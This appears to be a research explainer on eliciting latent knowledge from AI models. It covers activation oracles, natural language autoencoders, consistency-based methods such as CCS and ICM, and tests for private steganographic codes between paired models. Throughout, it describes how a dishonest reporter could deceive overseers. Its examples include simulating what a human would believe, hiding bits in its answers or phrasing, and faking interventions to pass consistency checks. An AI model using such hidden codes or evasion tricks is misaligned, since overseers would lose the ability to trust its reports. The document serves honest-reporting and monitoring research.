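All of these have known answers, so an activation oracle learns from L_answers without L_aux, while an NLA does the reverse. No second model learns to read the oracle's answers, so training does not reward a private code. But it also does not directly reward honesty on questions that lack labels, and researchers have to hope that accuracy on known answers carries over. Training an oracle takes less compute than training an NLA. An oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. Reinforcement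 learning for the NLA of the much smaller Gemma-3-27B took about six times as many chip-hours, on older chips.

Some of this accuracy carries over. The researchers tested oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. The oracles had never received activations from such models before. When the secret was a word that the model hinted at but never said, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. When the secret was an instruction in an encoded part of the prompt, the figures were 59% for the oracle and 52% for the best earlier method.

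In a harder test, researchers trained the target models on facts about 100 invented people. The prompt gave only a name, and the oracle had to answer questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while an untrained copy of an open model was right about 5% of the time. The target models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions, so limiting the possible answers does not always make a fact easier to extract.

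### How much the wording matters

For each secret-keeping test, the researchers wrote two questions and reported results for the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. This is a reasonable procedure, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such set. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that scores moved by about 10% in either direction when they simply reworded a question, for example from "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

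*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a larger effect. The target model had to choose between walking and driving, and the activations included tokens where it had already written its choice, so the oracle should have found the answer easily. The researchers kept the activations the same and changed only the question:

| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
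| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

The last question did best, but it also gave the oracle the two possible answers. Random guessing between them would produce 8 correct answers on average, and 11 or more about one time in ten, so part of the improvement may come from the guess being easier. The paper concludes that researchers cannot interpret an oracle's failure to find something unless they have checked that the same wording works on a case with a known answer.

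Even that check may not be enough if an oracle has trouble with one subject. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for specific concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words.

Oracles can also be biased toward one answer to yes/no questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles built on Qwen models often answered "No" whatever the question was. On a test for sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, one oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when the correct answer was yes, and ranking the examples by that probability gave an AUC of 0.83. As with soft concepts, the probabilities carried information that the plain answer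 discarded. Here the researchers could use this information because they knew what it referred to and could check it against labels.

### Guesses that a question invites

An oracle can infer from a question what the researcher has in mind and give a plausible answer based on that. Discussing the unexpected Russian reply, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pointed out that an oracle asked about Russian could have guessed that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. They gave more weight to the NLA explanations because these mentioned Russian without any such prompt.

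A mention in an open description can be much stronger evidence than a "yes" to a direct question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is hiding a certain belief. If an oracle answers "yes" to a direct question 80% of the time when the belief is present and 20% of the time when it is absent, a "yes" raises the probability to only about 4%. If an open description mentions the belief 10% of the time when it is present and 0.1% of the time when it is absent, a mention raises the probability to about 50%.

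A description that omits the belief is much less informative. It lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.9%, while a "no" from the oracle lowers it to about 0.25%. Open descriptions are therefore better for discovering something unexpected. Direct questions could be better for ruling something out, but not if the oracle answers "no" by default or does not understand the wording.

Open questions don't prevent guessing either. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up an explanation about making brand names memorable. They found its made-up explanations harder to interpret than an NLA's, because the oracle builds them around the question. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and that oracles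 confidently made things up when pushed to be specific.

Bauer and colleagues traced some of this to the training questions. Many asked for details of a complicated prompt that were probably hard to recover from the activations, so an oracle could learn to guess. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new questions by splitting a target model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part. The questions were meant to have answers that could not be inferred from the text of the first part but might be recovered from its activations. With these questions, the oracle's average score across a set of tests, adjusted so that guessing earns 0, rose from 0.24 to 0.31. Other changes, such as giving the oracle activations from several layers, raised it to 0.44.

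They also tried asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only when at least eight of the ten samples agreed. On the secret-word test, this raised the share of correct answers from 47% to 94%, but left only 19% of the cases with an answer. The filter removes guesses that vary between samples, but not errors the oracle makes every time.

Designers may be able to combine the two approaches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalisers from several stages of NLA training and trained them further to answer questions. The resulting oracles did better than one trained on questions alone, although more reinforcement learning beforehand did not always help. Starting instead from a model trained only to reproduce the text before an activation took less compute and often worked about as well. But after two or three million examples of this text-reproduction training, some oracles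 tried to reproduce the text on one of the tests instead of answering the question.

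## Requiring answers to be consistent

If people ask only questions they can check, the reporter never has to answer the ones that matter most. A consistency rule lets people ask those questions too, but penalises the reporter when its answers can't all be true. For example, a person who can't tell whether a robber took the diamond can still notice that one answer places it in the vault and another in a van.

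The loss then has a third term:

loss = L_answers + λ × L_aux + μ × L_consistency

L_consistency measures how badly the answers contradict each other, as judged by a person or a checking model, and μ is its weight. An honest reporter should do well, because facts about a single world agree with each other. A human simulator should too, because a person watching the video usually forms a coherent picture of the room. The term mainly penalizes reporters that use each unsettled answer separately to carry information.

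### Counting the coherent answers

In the running example, people cannot determine four of the ten yes/no answers from the video. Earlier, the four facts were independent. Suppose instead that they are whether the diamond is on the pedestal, whether the camera is working properly, whether the roof hatch is intact and whether the door lock is intact. Suppose also that a thief has to hack the camera and break in through exactly one entrance, and that nobody tampers with anything for another reason. Then only three of the sixteen possible sets of answers are coherent.

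| What happened | Diamond | Camera | Hatch | Lock | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| Theft through the roof | No | No | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| Theft through the door | No | No | Yes | No | 0.05 |

*The coherent sets of answers to the four unsettled questions. Illustrative figures.*

A reporter that uses its answers as a code has three signals left, so it can send at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, down from 4. To send that much, it has to use all three equally often, and so report a theft two-thirds of the time, whether or not there was one. Honest answers carry 0.90 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.57 bits.

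The code still carries about 1.0 bits more information than honest answers, down from 2.1. As before, honest answers could match the code only if every coherent set of answers were equally likely.

Designers could also require the reporter to describe each kind of event as often as a person would expect. In this example, the code would then carry at most 0.57 bits and tie with honest reporting, as the threshold code did earlier. It would report a theft one time in ten, but not when a theft took place.

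Requiring consistency also makes a code harder to compute, because the reporter has to find a whole world that fits its message. An honest reporter doesn't need to search for one, because the predictor has already computed a coherent world.

### Small changes in the predictor's state

Sam Marks won a prize in the ELK contest for a rule about how answers change between similar situations. For example, a thief might rob the vault ten times, each time covering the camera with a screen that shows the diamond, and raising the screen twice as fast as the time before. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine robberies, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames, so the video shows nothing unusual. The last two robberies are almost identical, and a direct translator reports a theft in both. A human simulator reports a theft in the first nine, then abruptly answers that the diamond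 is safe in the tenth.

Training could therefore penalise a reporter for giving very different answers when the predictor's activations are nearly the same. The Alignment Research Center responded with the counterexample of a predictor that stores its picture of the room as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the list but reverses the sentence's meaning. The direct translator then has to change its answer abruptly, and a human simulator's answers could easily change more smoothly. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because a tiny difference in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later.

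The rule also does little against simple codes. The threshold code changes an answer only when one activation entry crosses a particular value, so most small changes in the predictor's state do not affect the answer.

Other entrants, including Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, similarly proposed training a series of increasingly capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalising large differences between one reporter and the next. For the weakest predictor, honest translation may be the simplest way to answer. After that, updating an honest reporter for each new predictor should take a smaller change than turning it into a human simulator.

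This could fail when a predictor learns a completely new way of forecasting. The new method may contribute little at first, but an honest reporter needs a full translator for it right away. Adding a human simulator for that method could be simpler than adding a translator. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

### Changing one answer and checking the rest

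Abram Demski proposed changing one of the reporter's answers and checking whether the others change accordingly. One round would go as follows:

1. A person questions the reporter about a situation and picks an answer to change, for example from "the diamond is on the pedestal" to "a thief has taken the diamond".
2. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter give the new answer.
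3. The predictor reruns the part of its computation that depends on those activations.
4. The reporter answers other questions from the new state, with no record of the change, and the person judges whether the answers fit.

The person chose the change, so they know about the theft even if the predicted video still shows a diamond. A human simulator that works only from the video will say that nobody has been in the vault, and the person will notice the contradiction. A direct translator reads the theft from the new state, so its other answers should be consistent with the theft.

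The search is easiest if each fact has a fixed place among the activations, but the predictor may not be organised that way. It could store a list of claims in an internal language, with the position of each claim depending on what it happened to detect first.

A reporter could also fake the intervention. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, the reporter monitors one fixed part of the predictor's activations, called the "signal". As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If the signal looks altered, it treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose a thief has taken the diamond", and simulates a human who has watched the video and accepts that supposition.

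Writing this message can take a much smaller change than a realistic theft would, so the search selects the message. The reporter's answers then fit the theft and pass every consistency test, even though the reporter still simulates a human in ordinary use. With this test, the reporter has a new use for hidden information, which is to learn what the person already knows.

### Agreement among several reporters

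Designers could train several reporters from different starting weights or on different data and keep those that agree. As with swapping notes between models, this helps against codes the reporters don't share. Two reporters with unrelated sign codes would agree on all four unsettled answers only one time in sixteen.

But human simulators would also agree with each other. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that selecting for agreement can help only if some of the reporters are already honest. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will usually be the majority, so the rule will usually favor them. Producing even one honest reporter would already solve most of the problem.

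### Making honest answers pay for themselves

In 2021, before the ELK report, Christiano tried to use agreement to cancel the human simulator's advantage in simplicity. A model that forecasts the world must represent how people talk. To imitate them, it only has to look up its prediction of what they will say, while honest translation requires a separate account of what words mean. For illustration, imitation might take 1,000 bits to specify and honest translation 10,000.

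Christiano's scheme puts two outputs, called heads, on one model of the world. One head translates honestly and the other imitates people. Training first chooses the parameters for both heads and most of the world model, then the parameters for how people behave. The second stage allows only models of human behaviour that make the two heads agree.

This condition narrows the options a great deal, because the imitating head can match honest answers only if the people in the model use words correctly. If only one in 2^10,000 models of human behaviour meets the condition, it saves 10,000 bits:

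world model + 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = world model + 1,000

A model that only imitates people has the same total. The honest head has offset what it added to that total but has gained no advantage, so Christiano planned a further step to favour it, using labels from a second, more careful process.

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, described several ways it could fail. As in the game between builder and breaker, he looked for models that took no more bits to specify than the intended one but did something else.

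In some of his counterexamples, a model uses the agreement condition to save bits elsewhere. A dishonest model could move its entire world model into the second stage and replace the agreement test with a test of whether the world is logically consistent. An honest model could run both tests, but their savings might overlap, and the honest head would then save fewer bits than it takes to specify. A more damaging version tests whether the model can predict one part of each training input from another. This test could determine most of the world model, including language, and leave the honest head almost no bits to save.

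To prevent this, Hubinger considered requiring agreement on all possible inputs instead of only the training data. Many of these inputs would be beyond human understanding, so the test has to skip questions people could not be expected to answer. But a model could then represent people as understanding nothing, which Hubinger called "rocks for brains". The test would skip every question, so the agreement condition would save no bits. He considered this problem close to fatal for the revised scheme.

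A model could also avoid difficult cases by changing what the people in it do. If none of them ever chooses to live for a million years, the model does not have to predict what a person of that age would say. Hubinger suggested partial remedies, such as restricting the test to basic facts that designers can specify without a model of people.

A commenter objected that open questions have many honest answers, so the honest head would have to choose the same answer as a person to agree with the imitating head. Doing that reliably might require predicting the person anyway.

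### Consistency as the only training signal

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested whether they could use consistency to find a language model's knowledge without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe on the model's activations and uses no auxiliary model.

For each yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they ran the model on one text that answered "Yes" and one that answered "No", and recorded an activation from each. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and did the same for "No", so that the probe would not simply detect the last word. The probe then estimated p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. For each question, the loss is

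[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term rewards confidence. If p⁺ is 0.8 and p⁻ is 0.3, the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Answering 0.5 to everything is consistent but has a loss of 0.25. The loss is zero when p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0, and also when the two values are swapped, so it does not determine whether a high probability means "true" or "false". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

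On ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. For the most affected model, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. However, correctly answered examples affected the models similarly, so the prompts may have been confusing rather than misleading. The study did not test models that were actively lying.

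### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. Take any yes/no feature of a question and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

In the vault, the feature could be whether the camera shows a diamond or whether a person would believe that the diamond is safe. A human simulator can therefore achieve a perfect score. They also showed, using a slightly corrected version of the loss, how to convert any probe into one for an arbitrary feature without changing its loss. The conversion replaces the probe's output p with 1 − p wherever the probe and the feature disagree.

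The proofs show that such probes can exist, but they don't show that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. To test what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS probes no longer did better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them identified the added word every time.

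In a more realistic test, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. This looks like a reporter giving someone else's beliefs, although the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

Another test avoided that ambiguity by using examples in which Alice answered wrongly whenever the subject was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given and the rest gave the correct topic, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

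CCS's predictions were also similar to those of principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, without requiring consistency. This suggests that much of CCS's performance came from the paired texts rather than the consistency requirement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) grouped similar pairs and normalised each group separately to reduce the influence of distracting features. This can remove a distracting feature only if the groups reflect it.

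Farquhar and colleagues expected further consistency rules to have the same weakness. A language model can predict internet text better if it represents what many people and political groups believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be consistent. They doubted that the model would have few enough consistent features for someone to list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge.

### Labels that predict each other

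Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a method from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, adds a requirement that the answers follow a common pattern. It searches for a set of true/false labels D with a high score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

To compute P(D), the researchers show the language model all the labelled examples except one and take the log probability it assigns to the missing label. They repeat this for every example and add up the results. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both being labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

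Suppose the statements are "lying is more harmless than honesty", "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code" and the reverse of each. Labelling the first two false and their reverses true avoids contradictions and follows a pattern the model recognises. If the search didn't count contradictions, it could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability based on the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the result if the score rises. If the score falls, it still keeps the result with probability e^(Δ/T), which lets it move away from poor early labels. Here Δ is the change in score and T is a "temperature" that decreases over time. With the paper's settings, the search accepts a drop of 2 points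 82% of the time at the first step and about 21% of the time at the thousandth.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels the search had found. They tested the models on checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca).

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on external labels |
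|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

*Test accuracy reported by Wen and colleagues. The external labels are the correct answers for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and crowdsourced human judgements for Alpaca.*

The method also worked on a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators correctly identified the man's post 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, as did training on the correct labels. The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

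The mutual predictability of the labels seems to matter more than the explicit check for contradictions. Removing the check reduced accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, although on Alpaca the search without it almost always gave every example the same label. The researchers also corrupted correct labels at random until they were as accurate as ICM's. Models did substantially worse with these labels than with ICM's, which suggests that ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task.

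ICM finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, compared training on correct labels with several methods simpler than ICM to find out which parts of ICM matter. In one, the model labels examples repeatedly, each time using its previous labels as the examples in its prompt. This method produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

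*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to the values of different personas, where each question's correct label is the majority answer for the given persona. The same kind of search can therefore be used to look for several sets of opinions, which may conflict with each other or with what the model believes. Farquhar and colleagues described a similar problem.

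### Why coherent answers are often right

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offered an explanation for the success of such methods. They defined the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The coherence of a set of answers is the sum of the log probabilities that a pretrained language model gives to each answer after seeing the earlier ones. If the order of the answers makes no difference, this sum is the log probability of the whole set, and its negative is the number of bits needed to describe the set. Maximising coherence therefore selects the answers that are easiest to compress. ICM uses a similar measure, but the model predicts each answer from all the others.

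In one example, someone chooses sauces for burgers and fries. Mustard on burgers is more likely than mayonnaise, at 35% to 30%. But a person who has mayonnaise on burgers always has it on fries too, so mayonnaise on both is the most probable and most coherent combination.

Qiu and colleagues proved that, among methods that favour compressible answers, the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from using the probability distribution closest to the one that generated the data. They considered a pretrained model the best available approximation of that distribution. The method is therefore less unsupervised than it appears, because the useful information was already in the model's training. They also found that optimising too hard for coherence could trap the search in a narrow set of answers, so they stopped the search early.

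The vault example shows how much this depends on the pretrained model. With the probabilities in the earlier table, "no theft" takes 0.15 bits to describe and each kind of theft takes 4.3 bits. A coherence score based only on those probabilities would always favour "no theft", the same answer a human simulator gives. It could favour a true report of a theft only if its probabilities also reflected the predictor's information about the tampering.

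### Tests with misleading features

One participant in *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, an online discussion of ICM, described the method as an attempt at an average-case version of ELK. They said its value would depend on how well it works when an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared CCS and other unsupervised methods with probes trained on easy, labelled questions. Instead of ICM, they used repeated labelling, which needs less compute.

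Some of their datasets contained a feature more prominent than truth. In one, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. In another, each public statement had both a factual rating and a political leaning. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. In the vault, what a person would believe could be similarly prominent.

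Other tests varied the mix of examples. One used sequences of computer commands, where either 99% or all of the training examples were safe, and the method had to rank malicious sequences below safe ones. CCS was designed for balanced data, but hidden thefts would probably also be rare. Another test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics.

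No method performed reliably well on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues then tried combining several unsupervised predictors, hoping that at least one predicted the truth. They also tried combining unsupervised training with easy labelled questions to exclude irrelevant features. Both sometimes did better than the existing methods but recovered only part of the lost performance.

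## Testing for a private code between the two models

Consistency rules and limits on answers don't rule out a private code, so anyone relying on a trained pair has to test for one. Wording is part of a private code if the reconstructor relies on it, its plain meaning is false, and only the trained pair shares the convention behind it. Most tests check only part of this definition, so auditors need several.

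The easiest check is to read the explanations, or have a language model read them. This is enough to notice garbled text like that in Anthropic's early runs, but a model can miss a much simpler signal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood took explanations from runs where a user's opinion had changed the target model's answer and planted the same unusual word in each. Sood then showed a language model pairs of explanations, one with the planted word and one from a run where the opinion had not changed the answer, and asked which came from a changed answer. Noticing the word would have been enough to get every pair right, but the model was right 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for another, when guessing would give 50%. The model was asked to look for influence, not a code, but the result is still a reason not to trust a judge that reports nothing unusual.

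### Rewriting the explanation

A better check is to rewrite an explanation in different words with the same meaning, and run the reconstructor on both versions. The cost of rewriting is

FVE(original explanation) − FVE(rewritten explanation)

In the vault example, a paraphrase would remove the 40 bits that a reporter can hide in its phrasing, and the auxiliary model's error would rise. If the auxiliary model uses only the report's meaning, a perfect paraphrase does not raise its error.

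Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages of their explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training, so they concluded that there was little evidence of hidden encoding. Some drop is likely even without a code, because paraphrases are imperfect and the reconstructor has learned from one style of writing. But a code that develops during training should make the drop grow.

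Two harsher rewrites lowered the FVE substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. One shortened each explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The researchers expected these losses because both rewrites remove information. That explains the result for the summaries well, but the coherence result is harder to interpret because it suggests that the reconstructor had been using claims that could not all be true, perhaps as loose hints about the subject or as a code.

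Dingeto ran similar tests on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Synonyms for individual words | 0.70 |
| Words such as "the" and "of" masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

*Scores reported by Dingeto. The score is a cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and is not comparable with an FVE.*

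Paraphrasing preserved 89% of the score, while masking the content words removed nearly all of it. A code that relied on exact wording would have produced the opposite pattern.

These tests miss codes that depend on which claims are made. In the sign code, for example, a "no" carries the same bit after it is paraphrased or translated into French. Paraphrasing failed to remove the messages in *Hand and Brain* for a similar reason.

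An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows why this gap matters. A language model judged only 0.7% of the claims plausible for the NLA that began from deliberately false descriptions, but that NLA still ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary one. This may be because its explanations still quoted the last token of the text correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA warm-started only on the passage about the last token reached 0.67, which supports this explanation. Another possibility is that the false claims varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor had learned. Rewriting would not reveal this kind of code, which lies in the choice of claims.

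The same researchers added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every warm-start description. Reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 steps. Because the sentence never changed, it carried no information and only took up space. Training has no such reason to remove a code, which varies with the activation.

### Changing one claim at a time

Auditors can test the choice of claims by replacing them one at a time. If an explanation mentions a mirror, they change only "mirror" to "compass" and rebuild the activation from both versions. Dingeto calls a claim *grounded* if replacing it lowers the reconstruction score by more than a chosen threshold. A grounded claim can still be false, because the test measures only whether the reconstructor relies on it.

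In July 2026, Dingeto published an audit of 1,517 specific claims from the Qwen NLA's explanations of web text. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The real share is probably higher, because the method has low sensitivity. In a control that appended topics to explanations and ranked them by reconstruction score, Dingeto recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If flipping misses real dependence as often, the share of grounded claims would be about 7.5%. Repetition can also hide dependence, because when an explanation refers to a recipe in three places, changing one leaves the other two.

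Careless editing causes the opposite error. The first language model that Dingeto used to flip claims made a valid edit only 68% of the time. In most of the failures it also rewrote nearby text, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The published figures come from a different model, which made valid edits 99% of the time. Masking a claim's words with neutral filler gave almost the same results as flipping the claim, and it needs no editing model.

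Many of the specifics were probably never in the activation. A linear probe on a single position recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the general subject. Most of the ungrounded claims therefore look like confabulation. This makes the explanations less trustworthy but is mildly reassuring about codes, since a word that doesn't affect the reconstructor's output can't carry a message to it. A code could still escape detection if it repeated each bit in several places, because changing one of them would have little effect.

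Auditors can also test for a code by deleting claims from explanations and measuring how much reconstruction worsens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the claims in explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA and check them against the text. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, whereas the opposite would be likely if false claims carried most of a code. But this pattern held only on average and was noisy for individual texts. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims. The related claims could have conveyed the text's subject, or some of them could have served as signals.

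Sood instead tried adding a claim to 200 explanations from each of two released NLAs. The explanations were for runs in which a user had stated an opinion before asking a question. Sood appended a sentence saying that the opinion had influenced the model, a sentence saying that the model had reached its own conclusion, or an unrelated sentence. Reconstruction was no better with the true statement than with the false one, and it was worse with either than with the unrelated sentence.

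Sood suggested that training had never rewarded the verbaliser for reporting whether the opinion changed the answer. The result fits that explanation, but the reconstructor may also never have learned how to interpret such sentences, because the verbaliser did not write them. In that case, the test would not detect that the two models were conveying the same fact in coded wording.

### A toy world with known facts

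For a released NLA, nobody has a full list of what an activation contains, so it is hard to tell which grounded claims are false. Dingeto avoided this problem by using short synthetic stories. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, chosen at random from lists of 8 to 20 words. The target model was a small network trained on 120,000 of these stories. The activations came from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so they could not contain the last two.

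The NLA for this model was first trained on descriptions of whole stories, then by rounds of rejection sampling. In each round, the verbaliser wrote several explanations and trained on those that gave the best reconstructions. The reconstructor trained between rounds.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser wrote that she was at a market with a mirror, and that she would go on to paint and find a shell. The reconstruction score for this explanation was 0.94.

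| Word in the explanation | True? | Drop in score when flipped | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | True but barely used |
| market | No | 0.10 | Coded |
| mirror | No | 0.11 | Coded |
| paint | No | 0.14 | Coded |
| shell | No | 0.00 | Confabulated |

*One explanation from Dingeto's toy NLA, with a threshold of 0.05.*

The activity comes later in the story, so "paint" could not describe anything in the activation. Yet the reconstruction depended on "paint" more than on any other word. The verbaliser had learned to fill that slot with something, so the slot could carry a code, just as an unsettled question in the vault could.

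This kind of wording appeared in all five standard training runs, three with stories and two with a second toy world set in a marketplace. In the coded slots, the share of grounded claims was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share of true claims.

### Replacing the reconstructor

A false word that affects reconstruction may not be part of a private code. Any reader might learn something from "market" when the truth is "forest", since both are places. Auditors can check whether a word's effect depends on a private code by giving the explanations to a separately trained reconstructor.

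Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that never received the first pair's explanations, and repeated the flips. In the coded slots, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, which would not have happened if the new reconstructor had just been worse overall. A third reconstructor, trained on sentences with different templates and a different order of facts, gave results within about 0.05 of these. The original pair had therefore developed a convention that the new reconstructors did not share.

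The swap test's result depends on how the outsider learns. If it trains on the pair's explanations, it can learn their code too, and the difference disappears. It can also share a code without any contact, because two reconstructors that start from the same model and the same warm-start descriptions may settle on similar conventions. The contest entrant who proposed swapping notes between models acknowledged this.

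The outsider also needs trustworthy descriptions to learn from. In the toy world, researchers know every fact and can write as many true descriptions as they like. For a released NLA, they might use descriptions like those from Claude Opus 4.5, which are guesses. For a theft behind a hacked camera, they have no reliable descriptions. Without trustworthy descriptions, the outsider could misread an honest report, as a fixed auxiliary model could, and the swap could flag that report as a private code.

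The evidence on released NLAs is mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares each pair's own reconstructor with one from another family and reports private conventions in one of two NLAs. It also finds that a reconstructor can use plain English written outside the pair almost as well as its partner's explanations, so if a private code exists, it does not seem to have replaced ordinary meaning.

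### Measuring the gap in usable information

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a general measure. It compares what two readers can do with the same message. The *receiver* may be able to read a code, while the *sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that cannot. Classical methods look for steganography by comparing a suspicious message with innocent ones, but nobody has a sample of text written by language models that is certain to be innocent.

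For each reader, the usable information I is the improvement in its best achievable score on a task when it gets the message. This extends the earlier definition of usable information, which was based on surprisal, to any score, such as accuracy. The hidden part is the difference between the readers:

gap = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Dividing the gap by I_receiver gives the share of the receiver's information that the sentinel cannot use. In the vault, the auxiliary model would be the receiver, and a model limited to the ordinary meaning of the answers would be the sentinel.

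| Reporter | Bits for the auxiliary model | Bits for the sentinel | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, plain wording | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Honest, with 4 more bits in the wording | 5.9 | 1.9 | 68% |
| Threshold code | 1.9 | 0 | 100% |

*Illustrative figures for the four unsettled questions, assuming that both models can make full use of honest answers.*

Given a suitable sentinel, this measure can distinguish the threshold code from honest answers, which penalties on entropy or on moving away from the starting model could not do.

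The measure can be applied to the reconstructor swap. Chance performance scores 0 in Dingeto's tests, so each reconstructor's score is roughly the information it can use. In the toy runs, explanations scored 0.71 to 0.86 with the pair's own reconstructor and 0.17 to 0.38 less with the independent one. Depending on which drops go with which scores, the independent reconstructor could not use 20% to 54% of the information that the pair's own reconstructor could.

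Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on written reasoning, using the model that wrote the reasoning as the receiver. They trained models to track a series of coin flips using codewords. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a second could also use "East" and "West". Reading its own reasoning raised the second model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The hidden share was 92% when the sentinel could decode none of the codewords, 29% when it could decode only "Sun" and "Moon", and about zero when the sentinel was the same model as the receiver.

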